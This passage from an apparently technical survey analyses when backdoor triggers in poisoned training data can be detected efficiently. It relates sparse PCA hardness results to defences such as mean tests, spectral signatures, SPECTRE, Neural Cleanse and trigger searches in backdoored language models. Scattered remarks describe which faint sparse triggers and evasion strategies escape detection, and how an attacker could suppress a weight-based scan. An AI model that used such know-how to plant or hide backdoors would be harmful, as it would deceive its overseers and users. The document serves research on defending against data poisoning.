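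| Graphs built from an error-correcting code (Buhai and colleagues) | List decoding, in quasi-polynomial time | None |
| Graphs built from polynomials modulo 2 (Mao) | Rank of a matrix, in time proportional to the input size | None |

The first two examples depend on exact relations in the data. When each equation involves three of N variables, Gaussian elimination detects a planted solution once there are many more than N equations, while low-degree polynomials need about N^(3/2). But if a small constant fraction of the equations are wrong, elimination fails and no fast method is known below N^(3/2). Lattice basis reduction, which looks for short vectors in a grid of points, is just as sensitive to noise. Planted clique does not satisfy the noise condition either, because randomly replacing edges destroys the clique.

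Justin Holmgren and Wein found a method that does tolerate noise. Any few digits of a random word from a suitable error-correcting code look perfectly random, so every low-degree polynomial has the same mean on the word as on random digits. A decoder can still recognise the word after some digits have changed. The order of the digits matters in such a code, so this example is not symmetric. Buhai and colleagues found a symmetric example in which Adv shows no difference up to a degree that is a power of N. Under the conjecture, this should mean nearly exponential time, but list decoding takes only N^O(log N) steps.

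Mao's example brings this down to polynomial time. Each vertex has a hidden point, and polynomials in arithmetic modulo 2 determine from two vertices' points whether they share an edge. Any set of about (log N)² edges looks exactly like independent coin tosses, and the power can be made higher. The test picks about log N "anchor" vertices and √N others. For each of the others, it lists the edges to the anchors as zeros and ones, then appends products of those entries. The √N extended lists are linearly independent in a random graph, but in the planted graph the lists untouched by noise lie in a much smaller space, so some are linear combinations of others. The test still works with a small constant amount of noise because enough lists remain untouched.

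### Which of these features sparse PCA shares

Sparse PCA satisfies the first condition because its clean data are independent Gaussian numbers. Satisfying this condition gives little protection by itself, since Mao's construction also works for such data.

It also tolerates noise. Replace each sample x by √(1 − η)x + √η g, where g is fresh Gaussian noise and η is a small constant. The covariance becomes I + (1 − η)θvvᵀ, so the result is the same problem with a slightly weaker spike. A test that works over a range of spike strengths can therefore cope with some noise, and it cannot depend on exact relations as Gaussian elimination does. (Real triggers may be less noisy. A sticker that overwrites pixels with fixed values leaves exact repetitions, which the additive model does not contain.)

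Wein notes that sparse PCA does not quite fit Hopkins's symmetry condition. Reordering the samples or the coordinates changes nothing in sparse PCA, but Hopkins stated the condition for data indexed by groups drawn from a single set of items. Mao reports that Hsieh, Kane and colleagues proved in 2026 that if a stronger symmetry holds, with every permutation of the entries leaving the planted distribution unchanged, then a vanishing Adv up to a sufficiently high degree implies that no test works after noise. Sparse PCA cannot have this symmetry in the hard region, because exhaustive search works there.

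Both counterexamples that satisfy all three conditions hide a code built from polynomials over a finite field. The direction v in sparse PCA has random support and random signs, so there is no obvious algebraic structure for a decoder or a rank test to find. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is added, but stating such a condition naturally is an open problem. For now, applying low-degree bounds to sparse PCA relies on a judgement that it belongs with the many problems where those bounds have predicted hardness correctly. The planted clique reductions support the same conclusion without that judgement, but only for running times below quasi-polynomial, not for the longer running time exp(k²/d).

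### Cut-offs that separation does not rule out

The theorem does not rule out even every test based on a low-degree polynomial. It concerns means and variances, whereas a real test only compares the polynomial's value with a cut-off. A polynomial could usually be low on clean data and high on spiked data, but take enormous values on rare datasets. Its variance would then be so large that it would not separate the two cases in the theorem's sense, even though a cut-off would classify nearly every dataset correctly.

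The distinction disappears for unrestricted functions. De and Kunisky (2025) point out in *Computational and statistical lower bounds for low-rank estimation under general inhomogeneous noise* that a successful test, with output 0 or 1, is itself a function that strongly separates. This argument does not carry over to low-degree polynomials, because the test need not be one.

Wein calls ruling out cut-offs on low-degree polynomials an important open question. A partial result applies when low-degree polynomials rarely take extreme values on clean data, as with Gaussian data. In that case, a bounded Adv rules out cut-offs that succeed with a particular, very high probability, but not every cut-off whose error rates tend to zero. Wein knows of no natural problem in which a cut-off works but no polynomial of similar degree separates. The gap seems more likely to be a weakness of the proofs than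 something a defender could exploit.

### Sum-of-squares and statistical queries

Two other families of algorithms fail in the hard region. One is the sum-of-squares hierarchy of semidefinite relaxations. Earlier lower bounds for it agree with the low-degree results, although Ding and colleagues determine the exponent of the running time more precisely. Sum-of-squares algorithms try to certify that a dataset has no sparse direction with high variance. This is harder than detection and may be infeasible even when a fast test could tell clean data from spiked data.

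Certificates also explain why the semidefinite relaxation withstands small changes to the data that defeat other fast tests. A certificate limits the variance along any sparse direction, and *Sparse PCA: Algorithms, Adversarial Perturbations and Certificates* (d'Orsi, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) shows that such changes cannot greatly alter this variance. When there are far fewer samples than coordinates, an adversary can defeat ordinary PCA by changing each entry of the data by about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, even if the spike is strong enough for PCA to work on unaltered data. The paper then uses low-degree polynomials to argue that any fast method, not only sum-of-squares, needs a stronger spike to resist these changes.

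The other family is statistical query algorithms, which use only estimated averages. Wein describes a 2021 theorem by Brennan, Bresler and colleagues that, under certain conditions, converts lower bounds for statistical queries into low-degree lower bounds and vice versa. The query model is coarser, and Wein knows of no result in it that reproduces a sharp threshold such as √(d/n).

The three methods are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The standard proof technique for sum-of-squares bounds contains a low-degree calculation, and the 2021 theorem links statistical queries to the same calculation. All three methods wrongly suggest that systems of linear equations modulo 2 are hard to solve. Reductions from planted clique are more independent because they don't assume that the algorithm has a particular form.

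### Unequal noise and the recovery of the trigger

De and Kunisky extend low-degree bounds beyond the standard model to a matrix that is the sum of a low-rank signal and independent Gaussian noise whose variance differs from entry to entry. The best known method for this problem divides each entry by its noise variance, subtracts a correction from the diagonal and computes the leading eigenvector. They prove that for a broad range of signals, whenever this method cannot detect the signal, no low-degree polynomial strongly separates matrices with the signal from those without it. This is a step towards realistic data, since photographs also vary more in some places than in others. But their model adds noise directly to the matrix, and a covariance matrix computed from samples has a different kind of noise.

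A defender who wants to find the affected coordinates needs bounds for recovery, which are harder to prove than bounds for detection. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) derives recovery bounds from detection bounds. It turns a successful recovery algorithm into a test with very unequal error rates, then shows that even a fairly loose bound on Adv rules out such a test. Unlike the theorem for sparse PCA, this result assumes that if low-degree polynomials fail, so do algorithms for this test.

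One of Li's examples is an N × N matrix of Gaussian noise in which a hidden block has a slightly raised mean. If the mean is N⁻ᵃ and the block has N^(1−b) rows and columns, with a > 0, b between 0 and 1/2, and a + b above 1/2, recovering the block should take at least exp(N^(2a−o(1))) time. Yet if a + 2b is also below 1, adding up all the entries is enough to detect that the block exists. Similarly, if a trigger brightens every pixel it touches, a defender could have a quick way to tell that a dataset is poisoned but not to find the pixels.

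## Poisoned data as a mixture, with and without a clean mean

The hardness results for sparse PCA do not automatically apply to poisoned data. A mixture of clean and triggered samples has the same covariance as a spiked Gaussian, but it differs in other ways that a fast test might exploit, and the most useful of these is the mean. A defender who knows the clean mean can often detect a sparse trigger by doing little more than averaging the samples, but one who doesn't faces nearly the same hard zone as in sparse PCA.

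### Which moments differ

The table compares the moments of the mixture, projected onto v, with those of a spiked Gaussian of the same variance. The last column is for the worked instance (n = 5,000, d = 3,072, k = 9, ε = 5 percent) with a shift of one standard deviation, so δ = 3.

| Moment along v | Spiked Gaussian | Mixture | Worked instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | εδ | 0.15 |
| Variance | 1 + θ | 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ² | 1.43 |
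| Third central moment | 0 | ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)δ³ | 1.15 |
| Fourth central moment, minus 3 × variance² | 0 | ε(1 − ε)(1 − 6ε(1 − ε))δ⁴ | 2.75 |

A defender who knew v could detect the poisoning from the mean, the variance or the third moment, because with 5,000 samples each differs from its clean value by at least ten times the random error.

When v is unknown, the mean is easier to search than the covariance. The mean is a list of d numbers, and sorting it finds the k largest entries, which give the k-sparse direction with the largest average. The covariance is a d × d matrix, and nobody knows a similar shortcut for finding the k × k block with the largest eigenvalue.

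### When the defender knows the clean mean

If the clean mean is zero in every coordinate, the defender can average each coordinate over the n samples and look for averages that are too far from zero. The defender can combine the d averages into one test in several ways.

The maximum test uses only the largest deviation. In clean data each average has a random error of 1/√n, and the largest of d such errors is about √(2 log d/n). The trigger moves the average of coordinate j by εδ|vⱼ|, which is at least εδ/√k for some coordinate. The trigger therefore stands out when εδ/√k is at least √(2 log d/n), or equivalently when

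δ² ≥ 2k log d/(nε²).

In the worked instance this means δ² ≥ 11.6, a shift of 1.13 standard deviations per coordinate. A slightly smaller shift of 1.05 is enough for error rates of 5 percent, because only one of the nine averages has to cross the cut-off. At a shift of 1, the maximum test detects the trigger about 90 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the test that uses the largest diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. The two tests take about the same time to run.

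The chi-square test sums the squares of all d averages and multiplies the result by n. The trigger raises this total by nε²δ², while random errors make it fluctuate by √(2d). Neither amount depends on k, so the test suits triggers that change many more than √d coordinates.

Higher criticism, a method David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed, covers the cases in between. It converts each average into a p-value, the probability of a deviation at least that large in clean data. It then checks, at each cut-off, whether more p-values fall below it than chance would explain. For k below √d, it reaches the known limit for detecting a sparse shift in the mean, and it does not require knowing k or the size of the shift. It outperforms the maximum test only when k is between d^(1/4) and √d. Nine coordinates out of 3,072 is about d^0.27, so the two tests are nearly equivalent here.

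All three tests run in time close to the size of the data, and together they match the best possible test of the averages, up to constants. So testing the averages has no gap like the one in sparse PCA, and neither does estimating the mean. Brennan and Bresler (2020) point out in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* that keeping the k largest averages estimates a sparse mean to within distance τ using about k log d/τ² samples, which is the optimal order.

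The maximum test also requires few assumptions about the clean data. Its cut-off comes from a union bound, which holds even if the coordinates are correlated. The defender can estimate each coordinate's variance from the inspected data, because the trigger increases that variance by only about 5 percent.

### Mean or variance

The test based on the largest diagonal entry needs θ/k above 2√(log d/n). For small ε, θ is close to εδ², so the condition becomes

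δ² ≥ 2k√(log d/n)/ε.

The two conditions coincide when ε = √(log d/n), which is 4 percent in the worked instance. Both then reduce to δ² = 2k, a shift of √2 standard deviations per coordinate. The mean test can detect weaker triggers than the variance test when the poison fraction is above this value, and the reverse holds below it. This is because the mean shift is proportional to εa and the added variance to εa², so a rare but strong trigger shows up more clearly in the variance.

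The crossing point corresponds to √(n log d) poisoned images, or 200 among 5,000. A defender who inspects one class with 250 poisoned images should therefore prefer the mean. In the full training set of 50,000 images, the crossing point is at 634 poisoned images. There the same 250 images favour the variance test, which needs a shift of about 2.3 standard deviations, while the mean test needs 3.6. (This assumes again that all ten classes have the same clean distribution.)

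In practice, the defender usually has to estimate the clean mean from trusted images. With m trusted images, the random error in each comparison grows from 1/√n to √(1/n + 1/m). With 5,000 trusted images and 5,000 under inspection, the mean test needs a shift of about 1.5 instead of 1.05. The variance test, with clean variances estimated from the same trusted images, also needs about 1.5. With only 500 trusted images, the required shifts rise to about 3.5 for the mean test and 2.3 for the variance test. A small clean reference therefore removes most of the benefit of the mean test.

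### When the clean mean is unknown

Without a clean reference, the defender cannot tell that an average is 0.05 standard deviations too high, because clean images might have that average. The defender can only subtract the overall mean of the inspected data. This centres the clean samples at −εδv and the triggered ones at (1 − ε)δv, which removes the mean shift but leaves the covariance spike.

The calculation behind the earlier lower bounds suggests why the remaining problem should be about as hard as sparse PCA. The variance of the likelihood ratio depends on pairs of random directions v and v′ with inner product ρ. For the centred mixture, each sample contributes a factor of

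1 + θ²ρ²/2 + (1 − 2ε)²θ²δ²ρ³/6 + …

The spiked Gaussian gives the same first two terms but has no ρ³ term. If two supports share a single coordinate with the same sign, then δ²ρ = a², and the third term is (1 − 2ε)²a²/3 times the second. This ratio is about a quarter when the shift is one standard deviation. The mixture becomes very different from a spiked Gaussian only when the trigger shifts each coordinate by considerably more than one standard deviation.

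Brennan and Bresler, in the same 2020 paper, turn this expectation into a reduction from a variant of planted clique. Their intermediate problem, an imbalanced sparse Gaussian mixture, is exactly the centred mixture of clean and triggered samples. The tester has to tell it apart from N(0, I). If τ is the distance of the larger group's centre from zero, they find that no fast test works when n is well below k²ε²/τ⁴, logarithms aside. For poisoned data τ = εδ, so the condition becomes n ≪ k²/(ε²δ⁴), or

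εδ² ≪ k/√n.

Since θ is close to εδ² for small ε, this is the same barrier as in sparse PCA. The result requires k to be well below √d and covers poison fractions down to about 1/√n, or 1.4 percent for 5,000 samples. That limit fits the expansion above. At the barrier a² = 1/(ε√n), so for smaller poison fractions the shift exceeds one standard deviation and the higher moments begin to help.

The reduction starts from a bipartite graph whose vertices come in known groups, each with exactly one member of the hidden clique. This reveals a little about where the clique is, so the assumption that this problem is hard is stronger than the ordinary planted clique conjecture. Brennan and Bresler support it by showing that low-degree polynomials and statistical query algorithms still fail. To split the samples into unequal groups, they rotate the data with a matrix built from finite geometry, in which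 a hyperplane contains a fraction 1/r of all points for some prime r. The smaller group therefore contains a fraction 1/r of the samples. With r = 19 that is 5.3 percent, close to the worked instance.

### Results on sparse clustering

Statisticians had studied the same mixture as a clustering problem, usually with groups of comparable size. Verzelen and Arias-Castro conjectured that no polynomial-time test reaches the statistical threshold when the mean is unknown and the share of each group is fixed. Fan and colleagues later settled several conjectures about such mixtures, including some of theirs, for algorithms that access the data only through a statistical oracle.

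Löffler, Wein and Bandeira (2020), in *Computationally efficient sparse clustering*, place the centres of the two groups at equal distances on either side of zero. Their lower bound for low-degree polynomials assumes that a fair coin toss assigns each sample to a group, so it does not directly apply to a 5 percent minority. Their algorithm does not need groups of equal size. It uses a semidefinite relaxation to find the sparse direction, projects the samples onto it and sorts them by sign. Sorting by sign relies on zero being the midpoint between the two centres, and a defender does not know the midpoint between clean and triggered images.

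The table gives the thresholds with logarithmic factors omitted. In the first three rows, θ = ε(1 − ε)δ², which equals δ²/4 for groups of equal size.

| Result | Group sizes | Fast methods | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verzelen and Arias-Castro, detection | Unequal, but with fixed shares | Work above θ ≈ k/√n | Works above θ ≈ √(k/n) |
| Brennan and Bresler in 2020, detection | ε down to about 1/√n | Fail below θ ≈ k/√n, if the clique variant is hard | Not the subject of the reduction |
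| Löffler and colleagues, detection | Equal in the lower bound | Low-degree polynomials fail below θ ≈ k/√n, if θ is also below √(d/n) | Not the subject of the bound |
| Even and colleagues, clustering | Similar | Need δ² ≈ 1 + k/√n in high dimension | Needs δ² ≈ 1 + √(k/n) + k/n |

Even and colleagues treat any number of groups, and the last row gives their result for two. Both expressions include a 1 because no method can sort samples whose groups overlap almost completely, even with unlimited time. If k is below √n, k/√n is less than 1 and the gap disappears. With 5,000 samples, √n is about 71, so nine coordinates are well inside this range. For balanced groups at these values, sorting the samples would therefore have no large gap, even though detecting the mixture does. These results do not establish whether the same holds for a small poisoned minority.

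Löffler and colleagues also prove that a fast method for sorting samples even slightly better than chance would give a fast detection test, provided the signal is strong enough for detection to be possible at all. The test adds noise to turn each sample into two copies with independent errors. It sorts the first copies into groups, then uses those labels to compare averages in the second copies. With labels, the problem is again to find a sparse difference in means, which is easy.

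Löffler and colleagues also prove that the clustering gap closes when the two groups differ by a large enough constant in a single coordinate. The same idea suggests why, since that coordinate alone gives rough labels, which an algorithm can use to find the other coordinates. A trigger that turns one pixel from black to white may create such a difference.

### Outliers instead of a trigger

Robust sparse mean estimation has a closely related gap. An adversary controls a fraction ε of the samples, and the rest come from N(μ, I), where the mean μ is unknown and k-sparse. No method can estimate μ with error much smaller than ε, however many samples it has, because the outliers can imitate a shift of that size. Exhaustive search achieves an error of order ε with about k log d/ε² samples. The best known fast algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of this error but need about k² log d/ε² samples.

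Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds for Learning Sparse Mixtures, Robust Estimation and Semirandom Adversaries*, report that Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had proved that statistical query algorithms need about k² samples. Brennan and Bresler add the first reduction from a form of planted clique, which shows hardness when the number of samples n is below about ε³k². The 2020 bound of k²ε²/τ⁴ improves on this. When the accuracy τ is of order ε, the bound becomes k²/ε², which matches the number of samples the fast algorithms need.

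In the hard case in these proofs, the outliers cancel the mean. If the majority is centred at μ, the adversary places the outliers around −μ(1 − ε)/ε, and the average of all samples is exactly zero. Keeping the k coordinates with the largest averages then finds nothing, and only the covariance and higher moments still carry a signal.

Arbitrary outliers are a much more general assumption than a fixed trigger. In Peter Huber's model, a fraction ε of the samples can come from any distribution. In a stronger version, the adversary sees all n samples and then changes up to εn of them arbitrarily. An algorithm that tolerates arbitrary outliers also tolerates a trigger, but a proof that arbitrary outliers make a problem hard need not apply to triggers. Such a proof does apply when the clean mean is unknown, because the outliers in the hard case are a shifted Gaussian group.

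When the clean mean is known, the defender can test for the shift of εδv that a fixed trigger always causes. But outliers that lie symmetrically on both sides of the clean mean leave the mean of the data unchanged, so the defender must again rely on the covariance. The mean tests therefore depend on the poisoned samples all shifting in the same direction.

### Which clean statistics remove the gap

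Knowing the clean covariance does not remove the gap, since the sparse PCA problem already assumes it. A defender who doesn't know it is worse off because, as Verzelen and Arias-Castro explain, an unusually large eigenvalue is no evidence of a mixture if clean data could have any covariance. If the coordinates are independent but have unknown variances, the largest diagonal entry is useless, but an exhaustive search can still compare the variance along a sparse direction with the variances of the separate coordinates. This search does almost as well as it would with known variances, unless the trigger sits mostly on one coordinate.

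A defender who knows nothing about the clean covariance can still look for asymmetry, because a small poisoned group gives the data a longer tail on one side. For groups with fixed unequal shares, Verzelen and Arias-Castro show that an exhaustive search for asymmetry needs δ² of order (k log(d/k)/n)^(1/3). Testing one coordinate at a time needs δ² of about k(log d/n)^(1/3), and they do not know whether a better fast test exists.

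The table gives the shift that one-coordinate tests need in the worked instance, with error rates of 5 percent.

| What the defender knows about clean data | Test | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of each coordinate | Largest deviation of an average | 1.05 |
| The variance of each coordinate | Largest variance | 1.24 |
| Only that each coordinate is Gaussian | Largest skewness | About 1.5 |

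The skewness test looks attractive because it needs no clean reference, but it relies on clean coordinates being symmetric. Pixel values often are not.

The clean mean is therefore the statistic the defender needs, and its error must be well below εa, which is 0.05 standard deviations in the worked instance at a shift of 1. Even then, the gap closes only if the poison fraction ε is large enough. An exhaustive search of the covariance needs δ² of about √(k log d/n)/ε, while the mean test needs about k log d/(nε²), so the two requirements match when ε reaches about √(k log d/n). When ε is between √(log d/n) and that value, knowing the clean mean narrows the gap without closing it. With the actual constants for nine coordinates and 5,000 samples, the mean test overtakes the exhaustive search at a poison fraction of about 8 percent. At 5 percent, the exhaustive search still detects triggers with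 shifts between 0.84 and 1.05, but the maximum test does not detect them reliably.

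## Pixels, tokens and features: when real triggers fit the theory

The thresholds in the previous sections hold when the trigger adds a small shift to k coordinates in an arbitrary pattern and the background noise is independent. Most triggers that researchers have studied break at least one of these assumptions, usually in a way that makes them easier to detect.

### Patches

The standard image trigger is a solid patch, and a patch of 3 by 3 pixels (k = 27) can be in only 900 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. For each position, a defender can compute the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding 27 × 27 block of the sample covariance matrix. Scanning all 900 takes about 18 million operations, which run in a fraction of a second. Not knowing the patch's size adds little work, because a 32 by 32 image contains only 278,784 rectangles.

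This scan is the exhaustive search described earlier, but with far fewer candidates, so there is no statistical-computational gap. With 5,000 images of one class, 5 percent of them poisoned, and independent Gaussian pixels, scanning the 900 places detects a shift of about 0.5 standard deviations per colour value with error rates of 5 percent.

Real patches are usually much stronger than that. In CIFAR-10, a white patch raises a typical pixel by about two standard deviations, which gives a spike strength of about 5, while 0.78 is enough in the Gaussian model to raise the largest eigenvalue of the full covariance matrix. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corners of the images are almost always black, so their standard deviation is close to zero and a white square there stands out even if few images carry it.

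Most patches also overwrite pixels instead of adding to them, so the same 27 numbers recur in every poisoned image. A defender can find these repeats by listing the block of values at each of the 900 places in each of the 5,000 images, then sorting the 4.5 million blocks. Two natural photographs rarely have the same 27 values in a block, except in overexposed or completely black areas.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces of ten attacks on four image datasets. Patches changed a few pixels a lot, while triggers that warp an image or reduce its number of colours changed the whole image slightly. Neither kind falls in the hard region of sparse PCA, because a patch has too few possible positions and too large a shift, and a trigger spread over the whole image is not sparse. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with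 Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, had already observed that existing triggers were either visible or not sparse. The trigger they studied is both sparse and faint, so it comes closest to fitting the theory.

### Correlated pixels

In photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar colours and overall brightness varies from image to image. If, for illustration, every pair of colour values had a correlation of 0.3, the variance along the direction of overall brightness would be about 0.3 × 3,072 ≈ 920, compared with 1 for independent pixels. A white patch with a spike strength of 5 would go unnoticed beside that variance. This probably explains why Tran and colleagues found the signal in raw images too weak, even when they left out the random flips and shifts that usually move a trigger around during training.

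Correlation mainly harms tests that combine many coordinates, such as those based on the largest eigenvalue or the total variance. The test based on the largest diagonal entry avoids this harm because it needs only the clean variance of each coordinate.

A defender with a good estimate of the clean covariance can benefit from correlation between pixels. If two neighbouring pixels have unit variance and a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32. A trigger that changes one pixel by one standard deviation shifts this difference by more than three of its own standard deviations. Relative to the variance of the difference, the spike is ten times as strong. Faint changes to scattered pixels are the hardest case for sparse PCA, but they stand out against a smooth background. A solid patch gains much less, because only the differences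 across its edges change.

### Detection from a network's features

Training a network on the poisoned data takes polynomial time, so if the trained network responds to the trigger, a fast algorithm has already extracted the trigger from the data. This does not contradict the hardness of sparse PCA, because training uses labels and the samples in sparse PCA have none. The defender has the trained network but still has to find the trigger inside it, which is a different problem.

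A trigger that is sparse in pixels need not be sparse in an encoder's features. An encoder that multiplies each image by a matrix W, for example, turns the trigger δv into δWv, which usually has no zero entries if W has none. The defender can then no longer exploit sparsity, but has a stronger signal to detect.

Tran and colleagues used this signal in a method they called spectral signatures. For each class, they computed every image's features in a late layer of the network and found the axis along which these varied most. They then discarded the images furthest along this axis, removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images, and retrained the network. At most 7 poisoned images remained when there had been 500, and up to 57 remained when there had been 250. Even with 57 remaining, the retrained network put 2.0 percent of triggered images in the attacker's category, compared with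 74.2 percent before the images were removed and 1.2 percent for a network trained on clean data.

The spectral signatures method removes suspect images but does not test whether a dataset is poisoned, since it discards images from every class regardless. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if the average features of clean and poisoned images are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, which is about 11 at ε = 5 percent. The standard deviation is measured in the direction where it is largest, so strong natural variation makes the condition hard to meet.

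Natural variation can also defeat the method in practice. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with images of trucks labelled as deer and triggers of one to three pixels. In the three-pixel experiments, each poisoned training image carried only one of the three pixels, which splits one spike into three weaker ones. The table shows how often the model assigned triggered test images to the attacker's category after each defence.

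| Trigger pixels | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 63% | 83% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99% | 97% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 91% | 37% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 62% | 35% | 0.0% |

In the third row, spectral signatures strengthened the backdoor by discarding clean images and keeping the poisoned ones. The direction that separates clean from poisoned images often has little variance compared with the natural variation among deer, so the leading axis does not capture it.

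SPECTRE first rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. This requires the clean covariance, which it estimates from the poisoned dataset with a method that tolerates a small share of outliers. For a one-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images, the last step of SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images without rescaling, 51 after rescaling with the ordinary sample covariance, and 124 after rescaling with the robust estimate.

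Robust covariance estimation also has a statistical-computational gap. Hayase and colleagues report that an exponential-time method needs samples in proportion to the number of features d, while known fast methods need about d². A lower bound for statistical query algorithms suggests that no fast method can do much better. With 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, but each class had only 5,000 images. The researchers therefore kept only the leading directions of variation, about a hundred at most, and chose the number separately for each dataset.

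*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code rather than photographs. Triggers in these models worked every time, even with 1 percent of the data poisoned. An attacker can also try to make triggered inputs resemble clean ones in feature space. Tajalli and colleagues found that such attacks left smaller traces in the features but worked less reliably, while ordinary patches left large traces.

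### Learned dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In principle, this could make a trigger sparse again. If a single entry responded to the trigger and to little else, the defender could check the entries one at a time, because with k = 1 there is no gap between what can be detected at all and what can be detected efficiently.

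The evidence so far is mixed. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some dictionary entries responded reliably to the trigger and made good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off entries from another part of the network, the running state that passes from layer to layer, could stop it. An entry can therefore be useful for detection without helping to cause the behaviour.

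These experiments used prompts containing the trigger, which defenders normally do not have. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their dictionary-based methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A trigger may also use the same model components as ordinary behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing a language-switching trigger, and the ten most involved in representing the output language. Between three and six heads were in both groups, depending on the comparison. A trigger that reuses existing components may not add a new direction for a detector to find.

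### Searching for the smallest trigger

A defender who has a trained network but no poisoned data can search for an input change that activates the backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, did this for image classifiers. For each category, they used gradient descent to find a pattern and a mask that together send images from all other categories into it. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, for how much of the pixel the pattern replaces. The search minimises

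classification error + λ × (sum of the mask values),

where a larger λ favours a smaller trigger. The sum stands in for the number of changed pixels, much as the semidefinite relaxation of sparse PCA limits a sum of magnitudes instead of counting non-zero entries. A category that needs an unusually small mask is suspect.

The search flagged all six backdoored networks and none of their six clean counterparts. In two of the backdoored networks it also flagged categories the attacker had not targeted, 23 in one and one in the other. For the small white squares, the recovered masks were close to the true size, such as 14.7 pixels for a trigger of 16. In two other networks the trigger covered 7 percent of the image, and the search found a much smaller one in a different place. In one case the mask was 311 pixels instead of 3,481. These networks had evidently learned to respond to more than the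 attacker's exact pattern.

The search takes hours, while trying every set of pixels would take billions of years. For one network with 1,283 categories, it took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut. The search is fast because the network's gradients indicate which pixels to change, whereas an exhaustive search of the covariance matrix has no such guide. But the method is a heuristic, and gradient descent may miss a trigger. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) applies a similar penalty to one image at a time and flags images whose classification depends on suspiciously few pixels.

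Later work found limits to this approach. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that some classic search methods do relatively poorly on large triggers, such as a sine wave across the whole image, as one would expect when a search favours small masks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, adds that the methods can struggle when several triggers lead to the same category or when a trigger looks like a natural pattern.

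The search also needs clean images. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) adapts it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and recommends at least 1,000 images. The success rate of the recovered triggers fell by 5 to 10 percent with 500 images and by 50 to 60 percent with 100. The images don't have to come from the model's own training data.

### Single words

For text, a coordinate can record whether a particular word occurs. Suppose a word normally occurs in one text in 10,000. Its coordinate then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so inserting the word shifts it by 100 standard deviations. In 5,000 clean texts, the expected number containing the word is 0.5. If 50,000 words are this rare, there is about a 5 percent chance that any of them occurs in seven or more of those texts. Seven poisoned texts are enough to make the word stand out, and 250 make it obvious. Counting all the words takes a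 single pass through the data.

In real texts, a word scan will produce false alarms, because a batch of articles on one subject repeats rare names and some words naturally go with a label, as "delicious" does with favourable restaurant reviews. These false alarms form a short list that a person can check.

A defender without the training data can use the model to scan the vocabulary for trigger tokens. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning acted on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabularies of two small language models. The raw measurements were almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. After Khilar standardised each token's score against several clean fine-tunes, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.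 An attacker who knew the score and trained the model to keep it low could evade the scan without any trade-off.

Longer triggers are harder to find by searching. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares a new method with older ones on the one-token trigger "mb" and the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Several older methods recovered the single token in some settings, but they fell furthest behind the new method on the three-token phrase. Khilar also cites a competition in which gradient-based searches recovered only about 16 percent of triggers, roughly as many as random sentences did. Gradients give less guidance for text because words, unlike pixels, cannot change gradually.

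A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) avoided searching most of them by using the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. They prompted each model to reproduce training text, collected strings that kept recurring, and tested short pieces of them as triggers. They detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The method requires the trigger to be a fixed string that the model has memorised.

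### Combinations of words

A trigger may also require several common words together, as in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). Suppose that each of three words occurs independently in a tenth of all texts, and that the label is wrong in every text that contains all three and in no others. Then one text in 1,000 has a wrong label. Among the texts that contain a given one of these words, only one in 100 has a wrong label, so single-word counts show very little.

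In the extreme case, counts of fewer than r words contain no information about the label. Suppose each of d words is present with probability 1/2, and the label depends on whether the text contains an odd or even number of r secret words. Checking only r − 1 of the secret words doesn't help predict the label, because the last one is equally likely to make the total odd or even. If random errors flip some labels, finding the secret words is the problem of learning sparse parities with noise.

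A few hundred examples can contain enough information to identify four secret words out of 50,000, because the number of examples needed to find r words out of d grows only like r log d. But trying every combination means checking about dʳ/r! of them. At a billion combinations per second, the 1.25 billion pairs take about one second, the 2 × 10¹³ triples take about six hours, and the 2.6 × 10¹⁷ sets of four take about eight years. Gaussian elimination finds the words quickly when the labels have no noise, but theorists generally believe that with noisy labels, the exponent of d in the running time must grow in proportion to r.

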